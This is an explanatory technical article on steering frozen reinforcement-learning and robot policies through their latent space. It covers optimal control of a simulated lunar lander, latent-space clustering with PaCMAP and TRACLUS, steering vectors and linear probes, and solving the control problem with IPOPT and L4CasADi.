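# Steering a trained reinforcement-learning policy by optimal control in its latent space

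## What is being steered, and what optimal control adds

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Training produces a policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. This function is now usually a neural network, and its weights are the numbers set by training. Engineers who want a trained policy to behave differently normally train it further, which changes the weights. Steering by optimal control keeps the weights fixed, so the policy is called frozen. An optimiser chooses actions, internal signals or inputs that bring the network to an internal state associated with the wanted behaviour.

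### The loop and the network

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the policy receives the state of its environment and returns an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, and training aims for a high total reward per episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas, 2024) tests this kind of steering in LunarLander-v2, a simulated Moon landing. The state includes the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the action is one number for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. The reward grows as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and shrinks with tilt and engine use. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and an episode with a total of 200 counts as solved.

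A policy network computes its action in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed non-linear function. With two hidden layers, as in the policies that Remman and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, the whole computation is

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad z = \sigma(W_2 h + b_2), \qquad u = g(W_3 z + b_3),$$

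where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $g$ keeps the action within its permitted range. The entries of $h$ and $z$ are activations, the numbers that units inside the network output for a given input. For Remman and colleagues the policy's latent space is the space of $z$, the activations after the penultimate layer; in the smaller of their two policies $z$ has 64 entries. Other authors use the phrase for other layers, or for a random input to the network, so a claim about "the latent space" means little until one knows which vector they have in mind.

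The last layer receives only $z$, so two states that produce the same $z$ produce the same action. The network has no memory and computes $z$ from $x$ at every step, so changing $z$ requires either changing the state or overwriting an activation in the network. Changing $z$ is useful for steering if, as Remman and colleagues hypothesise, the latent space contains behavioural modes, regions in which the policy keeps to one kind of behaviour. A target vector could then represent a target behaviour.

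### The optimal control problem

Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics that looks for the best inputs to a system that changes over time. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the usual discrete form:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \Phi(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell_k(x_k,u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k,u_k), \quad x_0 \text{ given}, \quad g_k(x_k,u_k) \le 0 .$$

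The dynamics $f_k$ map the current state and input to the next state. The inputs $u_k$ are the decision variables, and the horizon $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. The running cost $\ell_k$ is added at each step (for fuel use, say), while the terminal cost $\Phi$ depends only on the final state. The constraints keep inputs and states within set limits, such as the engine's maximum thrust.

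To steer a policy by optimal control, the designer includes the policy's latent vector in the cost. Remman and colleagues set the running cost to zero and the terminal cost to $\lVert z^\ast - \pi_L(x_N)\rVert$, where $\pi_L$ denotes all layers of the network except the last and $z^\ast$ is the target. The optimiser then searches for actions that lead to a final state $x_N$ for which the frozen network computes a latent vector close to $z^\ast$. Compared with adjusting a network by hand and observing the result, this formulation requires the designer to specify the target, the limits on the intervention and how its effects develop over time.

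*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics $f$, where reward is cost with the sign reversed. Because $f$ is unknown, the learner has to run episodes to find out what its actions do. A trained policy is therefore an approximate solution to the control problem defined by its reward. Steering poses a second control problem, whose cost is defined in terms of the policy's internals.

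Optimal-control solvers often find only the best plan near their initial guess, rather than the best plan overall. An early input alters every later state, and with non-linear dynamics the cost can have several separate minima. In Lee's example of swinging a pendulum upright, one initial guess leads the solver to a clockwise motion and another to an anticlockwise one. A neural network inside the cost adds further non-linearity.

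A plan can also be open-loop or closed-loop. A timer that runs a radiator from six until eight is open-loop because it follows a schedule fixed in advance, even if someone opens a window. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts the heat accordingly. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) describes the trade-off. An open-loop controller cannot react to surprises, which rules it out for many unstable or random systems. But it needs no sensors and is far easier to compute, since it needs only one action per time step, while a closed-loop controller needs an action for every state that might arise. Model predictive control makes a plan, carries out the beginning of it, then takes a measurement and plans again. It is closed-loop because each new plan starts from a measurement.

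A frozen policy is a closed-loop controller. If an optimiser applies a fixed sequence of actions and then returns control to the policy, the system runs open-loop until that handover and closed-loop afterwards.

### Four places to intervene

An optimiser can change a policy's input, its internal computation, or its output. Generative policies have a second input, a random vector that they turn into an action, and the optimiser can change that too.

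| Where the optimiser acts | What it chooses | Access it needs | What stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment's actuators | A sequence of actions, up to the handover | A model of the environment; the policy's weights, and gradients if the solver uses them | The whole policy |
| Hidden activations | A vector to write or add at a stated layer | Reading and writing activations while the policy runs; often gradients, or a fitted model of how later activations respond | The weights and the observation |
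| The latent input of a generative policy | The vector that would otherwise be random | Setting that input and reading the resulting action; gradients in some methods | The weights, and the mapping from observation and latent input to action |
| The final action | A replacement for an action that fails a check | The proposed action; a model or learned estimate of which actions lead to failure | The whole policy |

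The optimiser uses the actuators to drive the craft or robot into a state from which the frozen policy behaves as desired. The hardest requirement to meet is a model of the environment. Remman and colleagues derived theirs from the mechanics of the lander, and they note that many environments that are more complex have no readily available analytical model. Gradients are easier to do without, because sampling-based planners, which Lee also covers, compare many simulated runs without differentiating any of them.

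Writing to a policy's hidden activations changes the computation between observation and action without directly changing the outside world. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a network trained by reinforcement learning adds a correction to a compressed internal vector of a robot policy pretrained offline. The later parts of the policy, which turn that vector into an action, remain frozen. The same correction can lead to different actions depending on the vector it is added to, so the method estimates future reward from the corrected vector rather than from the correction alone. A designer who has a linear model of how activations respond can compute the correction with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal feedback rule for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. A drawback of writing to the latent vector directly is that the result may not correspond to any real state, whereas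 steering through the actuators reaches only vectors that some real state produces.

Diffusion and flow policies convert a random vector, the latent input, into an action. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) choose this vector instead of drawing it at random. They treat the frozen policy as part of the environment, so the vector becomes the action, which the frozen network translates into a motor command. Almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn which vector to supply in each state. Their base policies were trained by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Because the method only needs to supply vectors and receive actions, it could run on a proprietary model over the internet.

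Other versions have additional requirements. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) sends gradients back through the base policy, which must therefore be differentiable. Its training objective also includes the base policy's own loss, so it is not purely steering a finished policy. *Dream to Remember* (2026) replaces the real environment with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows an action. This reduces the number of trials on the robot, but the steering can exploit the world model's prediction errors.

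A safety filter at the output requires the least knowledge of the policy. It lets the proposed action through unless that action would lead to unavoidable failure, in which case it replaces the action. Judging whether failure is unavoidable is hard because it requires predicting everything that could still follow. Residual policies also act at the output, but they use an additional network to modify the base policy's action instead of a rule to pass or replace it, as Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) describe in *OGPO*.

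### Why leave the weights alone, and why not

*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) divides methods for improving a trained robot policy into those that optimise the generative process itself and those that preserve the base model and learn a smaller steering interface. The plainest argument for the smaller interface is that training it takes less computation. π0, a general-purpose robot policy that Wagenmaker and colleagues steered, has 3.3 billion parameters. Standard fine-tuning of a diffusion policy also sends gradients back through every step of action generation, which is slow and numerically unstable.

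Further training can also damage abilities the policy already has. Every observation passes through the same weights, so an update that corrects one situation shifts the output in others, and the policy may lose abilities that nobody thought to test again. Patil and colleagues, who advocate retraining, describe a pervasive "dip" in performance when a policy moves from offline pretraining to online reinforcement learning. The plain version of their algorithm also over-exploited its critic, the network that estimates future reward. Runs quickly became shorter while success rates oscillated or stalled, so they had to add safeguards. Steering is easier to undo. In *Dream to Remember*, restoring the original noise distribution switches it off.

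An operator may lack both the reward needed to retrain by reinforcement learning and the demonstrations needed to retrain by imitation, but still have a recording of one successful episode, whose latent vectors can serve as a target. This argument doesn't apply to several of the methods above, which also learn their steering from a reward. A rare failure is perhaps a better reason to steer a policy instead of retraining it. A policy that nearly always works provides few examples of failure for retraining, but an optimiser can start from a single recorded state where the policy went wrong. Remman and colleagues deliberately chose such policies, with a high average reward and a low minimum.

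Retraining can add behaviour that the frozen policy does not contain. *Beyond Action Residuals* describes steering as suited to a policy that can produce the necessary motions but produces them in the wrong states or at the wrong time. Wagenmaker and colleagues likewise found that steering succeeds as long as the base policy shows some task-solving behaviour. Patil and colleagues, who developed a rival retraining method, tested steering on weaker policies. They gave each method the same imitation-trained flow policies, capped at 50% success, and withheld the original demonstrations. Latent-input steering fell short on simulated kitchen tasks, where the base policy was poor, and struggled with high-precision work, which they attributed to the later steps of action generation staying fixed. They attributed some of the instability they saw to running the steering method on flow policies, since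 its inventors had used diffusion policies for their low-data experiments. Their own retraining method was weaker on a set of robot-hand tasks with frequent rewards.

Even a competent base policy can be hard to steer, because a latent input changes behaviour only to the extent that the action responds to it. *AWLS* (2026) reports that this response can weaken late in imitation training, after task performance has levelled off. But Wagenmaker and colleagues tripled the training time of a base policy on one simulated task and saw almost no effect on steering, so the problem may depend on the type of policy or on the task.

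Retraining also keeps the running system simple. Lee points out that a trained policy is fast because it evaluates a network at every control step instead of searching through action sequences. An optimiser that plans while the robot moves has to do that search again and finish it by a deadline.

### Policies from different kinds of training

Much of the evidence on steering concerns policies that were not trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a policy on the states its own actions lead to, including its mistakes and recoveries. Imitation learning fits a policy to demonstrators' actions in the states they visited, without measuring success. Language models are first trained to predict the next token. Such a model can be treated as a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. When it writes alone, the next observation is the old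 text plus the new token, which an optimiser can compute exactly. A robot's next state depends on friction, contact and momentum, so the optimiser has to rely on a dynamics model.

These differences give reason to doubt that a result for one kind of policy will carry over to another. The latent input of an imitation-trained policy spans the variety among its demonstrators. A policy trained by reward keeps only the variety that training did not remove, which may be little. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) does apply latent-input steering to a flow policy trained by reinforcement learning. It freezes the policy and uses reward to learn which latent input to supply in each state. The learned input replaces zero, the centre of the noise distribution, so that the deployed controller always gives the same action in the same state. Wagenmaker and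 colleagues aimed instead to repair imitation-trained policies that often failed at their tasks.

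## Finding the part of the latent space that stands for a behaviour

Steering a policy through its latent space requires a target in that space. Training does not label the network's activations, so the researcher must find out which ones correspond to which behaviour. The researcher runs the frozen policy from many starting states, recording the state, the action and the latent vector at a specified layer at every step, and later how each episode ended. The researcher then looks for structure in the recorded vectors, either by grouping them with an algorithm or by comparing two sets labelled beforehand. A group of vectors does not by itself identify a behaviour, so the researcher checks what the policy does in that region before choosing a point or direction to steer towards.

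That check matters because a latent vector holds more information than the policy uses to compute the current action. If a policy has 64 units in its penultimate layer and outputs one number, its last layer computes a weighted sum of the 64 activations. Changing the vector in any of the 63 directions orthogonal to the weights leaves the action unchanged. Two vectors can therefore lie far apart, even in separate clusters, and produce the same action.

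### Drawing a map with PaCMAP

PaCMAP (Pairwise Controlled Manifold Approximation Projection) gives each recorded vector $x_i$ a position $y_i$ in a space with fewer dimensions, often two so that the result can be plotted. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, designed it to preserve both local neighbourhoods and the overall layout of the data. Older methods that preserve one well tend to distort the other.

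The algorithm works on selected pairs of vectors. Neighbour pairs join each vector to the ones closest to it. Closeness here means squared distance divided by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_i$ is the average distance from vector $i$ to its fourth- to sixth-nearest neighbours, which compensates for some regions being more crowded than others. To form a mid-near pair, the algorithm draws six vectors at random and keeps the second closest. Further pairs join a vector to randomly drawn non-neighbours. PaCMAP then moves the map positions to reduce

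$$w_{NB}\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10+\tilde d_{ij}} \;+\; w_{MN}\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10000+\tilde d_{ij}} \;+\; w_{FP}\sum_{\text{further}}\frac{1}{1+\tilde d_{ij}},$$

where $\tilde d_{ij}=\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2+1$ (some later papers leave out the 1) and the $w$'s are weights. Neighbour and mid-near terms grow with distance, so they pull pairs together, while the further term pushes pairs apart. A fraction of the form $d/(c+d)$ levels off once $d$ is well above $c$. With $c=10$, the pull between neighbours fades after a few units on the map. With $c=10{,}000$, the pull between mid-near pairs still acts across long distances and arranges the clusters relative to one another. The weights change over three stages, and the last stage keeps only the neighbour and further terms, as *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*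 (2024) explains.

The loss depends on the map only through the distances between positions. Rotating, flipping or shifting the whole map leaves these distances unchanged, so "left" and "up" have no meaning. Remman and colleagues add that the axes have no units, because PaCMAP mixes the original dimensions in non-linear ways that vary from point to point. PaCMAP also uses the original distances only to choose the pairs, not to calculate the loss, so a gap that is twice as wide on the map need not represent twice the difference between latent vectors.

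### Clustering trajectories in Mountain Car

A map of separate points ignores the order in which the policy passed through them. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) grouped stretches of trajectories instead. They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up energy because its engine is too weak to climb straight out of a valley from the bottom. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 100,000 steps and kept the best saved version. The reward was −1 per step and 100 at the goal, so a higher total means a faster climb.

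Remman and Lekkas chose 100 starting states from a uniform grid of positions and velocities, ran the policy from each until it reached the goal, and recorded the 64 activations of the penultimate layer at every step. They then used PaCMAP to reduce the 64 dimensions to 13. They chose 13 using principal component analysis, which finds the straight, perpendicular directions along which data vary most, because 13 such directions accounted for about 99.9% of the variance. Mountain Car's state consists of a position and a velocity, so the recorded vectors all lie on a surface of at most two dimensions. The extra directions reflect how that surface bends, not additional quantities that the policy tracks.

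The clustering algorithm, TRACLUS, first cuts each trajectory where its course changes sharply and replaces each piece with a straight segment. It then groups segments from all the trajectories, using a distance that combines two segments' sideways separation, lengthwise offset and difference in direction. Segments closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$ count as neighbours. A segment with enough neighbours is a core segment of a cluster. A segment with fewer joins a cluster as a border segment if one of its neighbours is a core segment, and otherwise TRACLUS labels it noise. Many Mountain Car segments came out as noise, so Remman and Lekkas assigned each of them to the cluster with the nearest segments and repeated this until the assignments stopped changing.

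Clustering directly in the 64 dimensions gave 17 clusters. At least one mixed several behaviours, such as accelerating right while moving right and accelerating left while moving right. After the reduction to 13 dimensions, TRACLUS found 42 clusters, and many of the old boundaries remained. Remman and Lekkas suspect that PaCMAP arranges the data in a way that suits TRACLUS, but they have not established the reason.

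More clusters are not necessarily better, and several settings depended on judgement. Remman and Lekkas set the 99.9% threshold by trial and error. The setting that mattered most was the number of neighbours in PaCMAP. To choose it, they drew two-dimensional maps for many values and picked the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories orderly. This procedure favours maps with visible clusters whether or not the policy has distinct modes. They used rules to set TRACLUS's two thresholds. They chose the $\varepsilon$ that minimises an entropy measure of how evenly neighbours are distributed among segments, then set the minimum number of neighbours to the average at that $\varepsilon$, rounded up.

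The clusters drew attention to a weakness in the policy along the boundary between states with enough energy to reach the goal directly and states without it. In one episode, the policy accelerated right, as it did in a cluster that seemed to represent a direct climb, then reversed. Remman and Lekkas forced the first action to be full acceleration to the left, and the episode's total reward rose from 17 to 22. In another episode, the policy began by switching direction. When they forced full acceleration to the right for the first three steps, the total rose from 37 to 41. Each step subtracts one point, so the car arrived five and four steps sooner, respectively.

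These corrections were hand-written actions at two chosen starting states. They show that the clusters helped to locate poor decisions, but they did not test any latent vector as a target. Remman and Lekkas concede that in such a simple environment, someone who knew the physics could have found the errors by watching the car.

### Clusters in larger networks, and the limits of maps

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, looked for clusters in the features of policies that play games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels. New levels matter because states in a game with fixed scenery may cluster merely from matching pixels. The policies were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. To each policy they attached a small network that compresses its features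 to two dimensions and assigns each result to the nearest of eight learned centres.

Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster and rated, on a five-point scale, whether each cluster consistently showed one skill. The average ratings for three games ranged from 4.10 to 4.30. One cluster also revealed that the policy relied on the wrong cue in the game Ninja, where the agent scores by touching a mushroom at the far right of the level. The policy switched to its approach behaviour when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not a mushroom was visible. In one episode without a visible mushroom, the agent paced back and forth on a ledge.

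This is limited evidence about frozen policies, because Zhang and colleagues trained the clustering module together with the policy. Their loss tightens the clusters in the policy's features, and the cluster number feeds back into the policy. When they mapped an ordinary PPO policy with t-SNE, an older method than PaCMAP, no clear clusters appeared. So a designer can train a policy to have interpretable clusters, apparently without lowering its score much, but a policy that someone else has already trained may not have them. Zhang and colleagues also chose the number of clusters. With eight, most clusters had a single interpretation, though a few had two.

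The t-SNE maps changed drastically when Zhang and colleagues halved the number of states or changed the random seed. Their own map did not change, because a function is fixed once it has been trained. Wang and colleagues warn that dimension-reduction methods in general can show clusters that are not in the data, or place points far apart that are close in the original space. PaCMAP reduces these faults but does not eliminate them.

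A two-dimensional map can still help researchers decide where to look. It may show that two episodes began with similar internal states and then diverged, which is how Remman and colleagues picked their lunar-lander target, or that a policy keeps cycling through the same few regions. But it cannot prove that the clusters it shows exist in the full latent space, and it gives no reliable measure of how far apart they are. No map can show that the policy's behaviour depends on the difference between them. Before relying on a cluster, researchers should measure distances in the full latent space, redraw the map with other seeds and settings, and check whether the cluster predicts what the policy does in episodes left out of the map.

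### Directions from contrasting runs

Researchers who already know which behaviour they want can skip the clustering. They collect pairs of activations at the same layer, $a_i^+$ from a run with the behaviour and $a_i^-$ from a run without it, and average the differences:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right)=\mu^+-\mu^- .$$

The result is a steering vector, a direction that one can add to activations to change behaviour. It is the difference between the two sets' means, so it reflects everything that differs on average between the sets. For example, if all the successful runs took place in daylight, the vector will also reflect lighting.

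The labels should also separate good behaviour from bad. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) wanted robots to cope with a displaced gripper. They contrasted successful runs with failed ones, all with the gripper displaced. Contrasting displaced with normal runs would have labelled some good behaviour as unwanted, because many runs with a displaced gripper succeeded.

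A linear probe, an alternative to the difference of means, is a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a quantity from activations. For two classes, it computes $w^\top a+b$ and uses the sign to choose the class. Logistic regression chooses $w$ to classify the training examples well. Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for the spread within each class, giving $w\propto\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance.

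A small example shows why the steering vector and a probe's direction can differ. Suppose a layer has two units. Three failed runs give the vectors (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three successful runs give (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, 4). The means are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so the steering vector is (2, 0). Adding it to each failed vector turns the failed set exactly into the successful one. But projecting onto this vector separates the sets poorly, because it uses only the first activation, which is 0, 2 and 4 in the failures and 2, 4 and 6 in the successes. A probe can instead subtract the second activation from the first, which gives 0 for every failure and 2 for every success. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to a failed vector also raises that difference to 2. But it sends (0, 0) to (1, −1), where the second activation is lower than in any recorded run, so a direction that detects a behaviour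 perfectly may be a bad one to steer along.

### Checking a direction before using it

A probe can easily reach high accuracy on its training data by chance. If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate them by label, whatever their labels are. In $D$ dimensions, a hyperplane can do the same for up to $D+1$ points, barring special alignments. A layer of a large network may have thousands of units, while an experiment may supply a few hundred runs, so a probe may classify every training example correctly without having found anything related to the behaviour.

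Hong and colleagues built their test around this problem. They studied world action models, robot policies that predict future images as well as actions. Developers make such models by adapting video generators to robot data, so the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues recorded activations with and without three disturbances (a shifted camera, a displaced gripper and noisy images) on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, a simulated manipulation benchmark. They averaged the activations over token positions to get one vector per sample, subtracted the members of each contrasting pair, and found the top three principal components of those differences. Then they projected both sets onto these three directions and fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes. Its score is the average hinge loss,

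$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-y_i(w^\top \bar x_i+b)\right),\qquad y_i\in\{-1,1\},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the projected vector and $y_i$ its label. An example on the correct side with room to spare adds nothing, an example exactly on the boundary adds 1, and one on the wrong side adds more. Zero therefore means clean separation, and a value near 1 means that the classifier does no better than guessing. With only three dimensions, a flat boundary can no longer separate large sets by luck.

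Two of the three models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, passed with clear separation, though the degree varied by task. LingBot-VA showed little or none. Across tasks and models, a lower hinge loss was associated with a larger gain from steering, both when a steering vector was simply added and when WA-LQR, the feedback controller developed by Hong and colleagues, was used. They conclude that steerability depends on architecture. Three models are limited evidence for that, and the results don't follow the obvious architectural division, since DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA both generate actions in a separate module but only DiT4DiT passed. Differences in training could matter as much. Hong and colleagues also found that only some groups of tasks share a direction, and they know of no way to predict which, so a designer has to repeat the test for each new setting.

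In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs that steering would be unreliable in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model fine-tuned on example dialogues and human preferences. He built steering vectors at layer 13 for 36 behaviours, each from 250 pairs of multiple-choice answers, and tested each vector on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

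Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences $a_i^+-a_i^-$ and their mean $s$. A cosine of 1 means that a difference points exactly along $s$, and 0 means that it is perpendicular. The other is the discriminability index along $s$,

$$d'=\frac{|m^+-m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(v^++v^-\right)}},$$

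where $m^\pm$ and $v^\pm$ are the means and variances of the two sets after projection onto $s$. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The two measures correlate but can come apart. In the two-unit example, pairing the runs in order gives perfect agreement, while $d'$ is only 1.

Braun also separated the classes with logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which left little or no overlap even for behaviours that resisted steering. This is not reassuring, because he fitted the probes to 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe can usually separate classes when there are fewer points than dimensions. A designer should test a probe on runs that were not used to train it, and should measure separation along the direction the intervention will use.

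A further check is to rebuild the vector from random subsets of the data. For most of Braun's behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one built from 500, and the vectors for steerable behaviours needed fewer pairs to stabilise. But a stable vector isn't necessarily unique. Seven wordings of the training prompts produced vectors whose cosine similarities to one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. Braun infers that some behaviours have no single direction that better data could reveal. He cautions that his results are correlations, since good separation and successful steering may both result from a tidy underlying representation. Applying his measures to a control policy trained by reward is a reasonable precaution, though his experiments don't provide thresholds for such a policy.

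### A point or a direction as the target

Remman and colleagues used a single point as their target because the region of latent space that corresponds to a behavioural mode is hard to define. One successful episode can supply a point, but a point fixes every coordinate, including those unrelated to the behaviour. For example, a latent vector from a good landing may also encode the craft's height and position at that moment, and the optimiser will then steer towards those as well. Ordinary distance also distorts the comparison because it counts every unit equally. In the Mountain Car policy, several of the 64 units were constant or moved almost in step with others, so a feature that many units duplicate would dominate the distance.

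A direction target fixes one number, the strength $v^\top z$ of the latent vector $z$ along a unit vector $v$, and leaves the rest of the vector free. It requires two contrasting sets of runs and has no natural limit on how far to push $z$ along $v$. Hong and colleagues added an averaged steering vector to Cosmos-Policy's activations while the camera images were noisy. Average success over five tasks was 26.6% without steering and 67.4% with the vector scaled by 0.1. Success fell to 32.6% at a scale of 0.15, and at 0.2 the robot never succeeded.

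A controller can avoid overshooting by measuring the strength and correcting only the shortfall, provided that strength distinguishes success from failure. In the two-unit example, the successful runs average 4 on the first unit, so 4 is the natural setting. The failed vector (4, 4) already has that strength, so the controller would leave it unchanged, even though adding (2, 0) would have turned it into the successful vector (6, 4). Low separability therefore undermines a measured correction even where a fixed one works. With a point target, the controller would still correct this vector, because (4, 4) is two units away from the successful mean (4, 2). But even if the target vector was recorded in a real episode, the system may be unable to get from its current state to one that produces that vector in the time available.

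## Driving the environment until the policy reaches a chosen latent state

In Mountain Car, Remman and Lekkas used clusters in the latent space to locate poor decisions and corrected two of them with actions written by hand. In their lunar-lander study with Kristiansen, an optimiser computes the actions instead, flying the lander until the frozen policy's latent vector is close to a chosen target.

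### From a failed episode to a target

Remman and colleagues trained two policies with soft actor-critic and ran each for 1,000 episodes. Policy A has two hidden layers of 64 units and averaged a reward of 134.9. Policy B has two hidden layers of 128 units and averaged 206. An episode counts as solved at 200, so Policy A's average is well below the threshold and Policy B's is slightly above it.

The method starts with an episode in which the lander crashed or failed to land in time. The researcher searches the PaCMAP map for a successful episode that began close to the failed one in latent space. A close start suggests that the policy represented the two situations similarly, so a short intervention might change the outcome. The researcher then chooses a state in the failed episode from which to begin the intervention and a later latent vector from the successful episode as the target.

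In the first case, Policy A let the lander drop straight to the ground, keeping the main engine off with a negative command throughout. Remman and colleagues suspect that training never included a similar situation. The matching successful episode began in the same corner of the map and differed mainly in that its lander was closer to upright. When that lander fired its main engine, the latent vector jumped to the opposite corner. Remman and colleagues chose their target from that opposite corner and began the intervention at the initial state of the failed episode.

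The optimiser then computes a sequence of actions, and the researchers apply the whole sequence from the chosen state and observe how the episode ends. The paper implies that the policy takes control after the sequence, for instance when it reports that after an intervention "the policy gets stuck" in a loop of its own, but it does not describe this handover.

### The optimisation problem and the lander's equations

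With a single target vector $z^\ast$, the problem as printed is

$$\min_{x,u}\;\lVert z^\ast-\pi_L(x_N)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f_e(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(x_k,u_k,k)<0,$$

where $\pi_L$ is again the network without its last layer, $f_e$ is a model of the lander and $h$ collects the limits on states and actions. Since only the final state counts, a plan may use as much fuel as it likes and pass through any latent vectors on the way.

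The model describes a rigid body with two engines. With $g$ as the acceleration due to gravity, it is

$$f_e(x,u)=\begin{bmatrix}x_3\\[2pt] x_4\\[2pt] \dfrac{-\sin(x_5)\,u_1f_m+\cos(x_5)\,u_2f_s}{m}\\[8pt] \dfrac{\cos(x_5)\,u_1f_m+\sin(x_5)\,u_2f_s}{m}-g\\[8pt] x_6\\[2pt] c_{\text{torque}}\,u_2/I\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the horizontal and vertical positions, $x_3$ and $x_4$ the corresponding velocities, $x_5$ the tilt and $x_6$ its rate of change. The main-engine command is $u_1$ and the side-thruster command is $u_2$; $f_m$ and $f_s$ convert them to forces. The mass is $m$, the moment of inertia is $I$, and $c_{\text{torque}}$ converts side thrust to torque. The main engine pushes straight up when the lander is upright and partly sideways when it is tilted. The side thrusters both rotate the lander and push it sideways, so the optimiser cannot correct the tilt without affecting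 the horizontal motion.

These expressions are rates of change, and the paper says as much by writing $f_e=\dot{\mathbf x}$. Yet the printed constraint sets the next state equal to $f_e$. Taken literally, it would put a lander at height 1, sinking at speed 0.5, at height −0.5 one step later. The constraint needs an integration step, of which the simplest is Euler's:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,f_e(x_k,u_k).$$

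With $\Delta t=0.02$, the same lander would be at height 0.99. *Learning for CasADi* (Salzmann, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2023) writes out this step in an example about a fish swimming upstream through turbulent water. Remman and colleagues use its software and presumably integrated their equations in a similar way, but they do not name the integration rule or give $\Delta t$, the horizon $N$ or the numerical limits in $h$. The horizon is the most important omission, because without it a reader can't tell how much of a landing the optimiser controlled and how much the policy did.

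The model also differs from the simulator. The policy observes eight variables, two of which record whether each leg is touching the ground. The model has only the other six and no ground, so it applies only in flight. It also treats thrust as proportional to the command. In the simulator, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the main engine is off for commands below 0, starts at 50% throttle at 0 and reaches 100% at 1, while the side thrusters do not fire for commands between −0.5 and 0.5. Remman and colleagues changed the side thrusters so that they can fire below 50%, but they mention no such change to the main engine. Unless their code rescales the command, a main-engine command of 0.2 would mean 20% thrust in the plan and 60% in the simulator.

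Remman and colleagues made two further changes that made the task easier. They removed the simulator's main-thruster noise and the random force on the lander at the start of an episode, and they added a way to start the lander in a specified state. The same actions from the same state therefore always produce the same flight, which favours the method because its plan is open-loop.

### Solving it through a neural network

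The unknowns are all the states and all the actions. A 50-step plan, for example, would have 300 state values and 100 action values. Remman and colleagues gave the problem to IPOPT, a solver for large non-linear problems. IPOPT treats each step of the dynamics as an equality constraint, so it can try state sequences that violate the dynamics during the search, as long as the final solution satisfies them. It is an interior-point method, which means it adds a penalty that rises steeply near each limit and weakens that penalty as the search proceeds.

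IPOPT requires derivatives. CasADi, a framework for setting up such problems, normally computes them from symbolic formulas, but it has no native support for trained networks. L4CasADi, which Salzmann and colleagues built, adds this support for networks written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It traces and compiles the network's calculation, then gives CasADi the network's output and its first and second derivatives. A policy written in another library requires a different tool, such as *L4acados* (2024), which works with a real-time solver called acados.

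The derivatives show how the latent target influences an early action. Let $r=\pi_L(x_N)-z^\ast$ be the remaining latent error and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $\pi_L$ with respect to the state. If $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the derivatives of step $j$ of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action, the effect of the action $u_k$ on the cost is

$$\frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert}{\partial u_k}=\frac{r^\top}{\lVert r\rVert}\,J\,A_{N-1}\cdots A_{k+1}B_k .$$

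From right to left, the terms describe how the action changes the next state, how that change passes through the remaining physics steps, and how the network turns the resulting change in the final state into a change in the latent vector. An error in any of these terms corrupts the signal, and the choice of activation function affects $J$.

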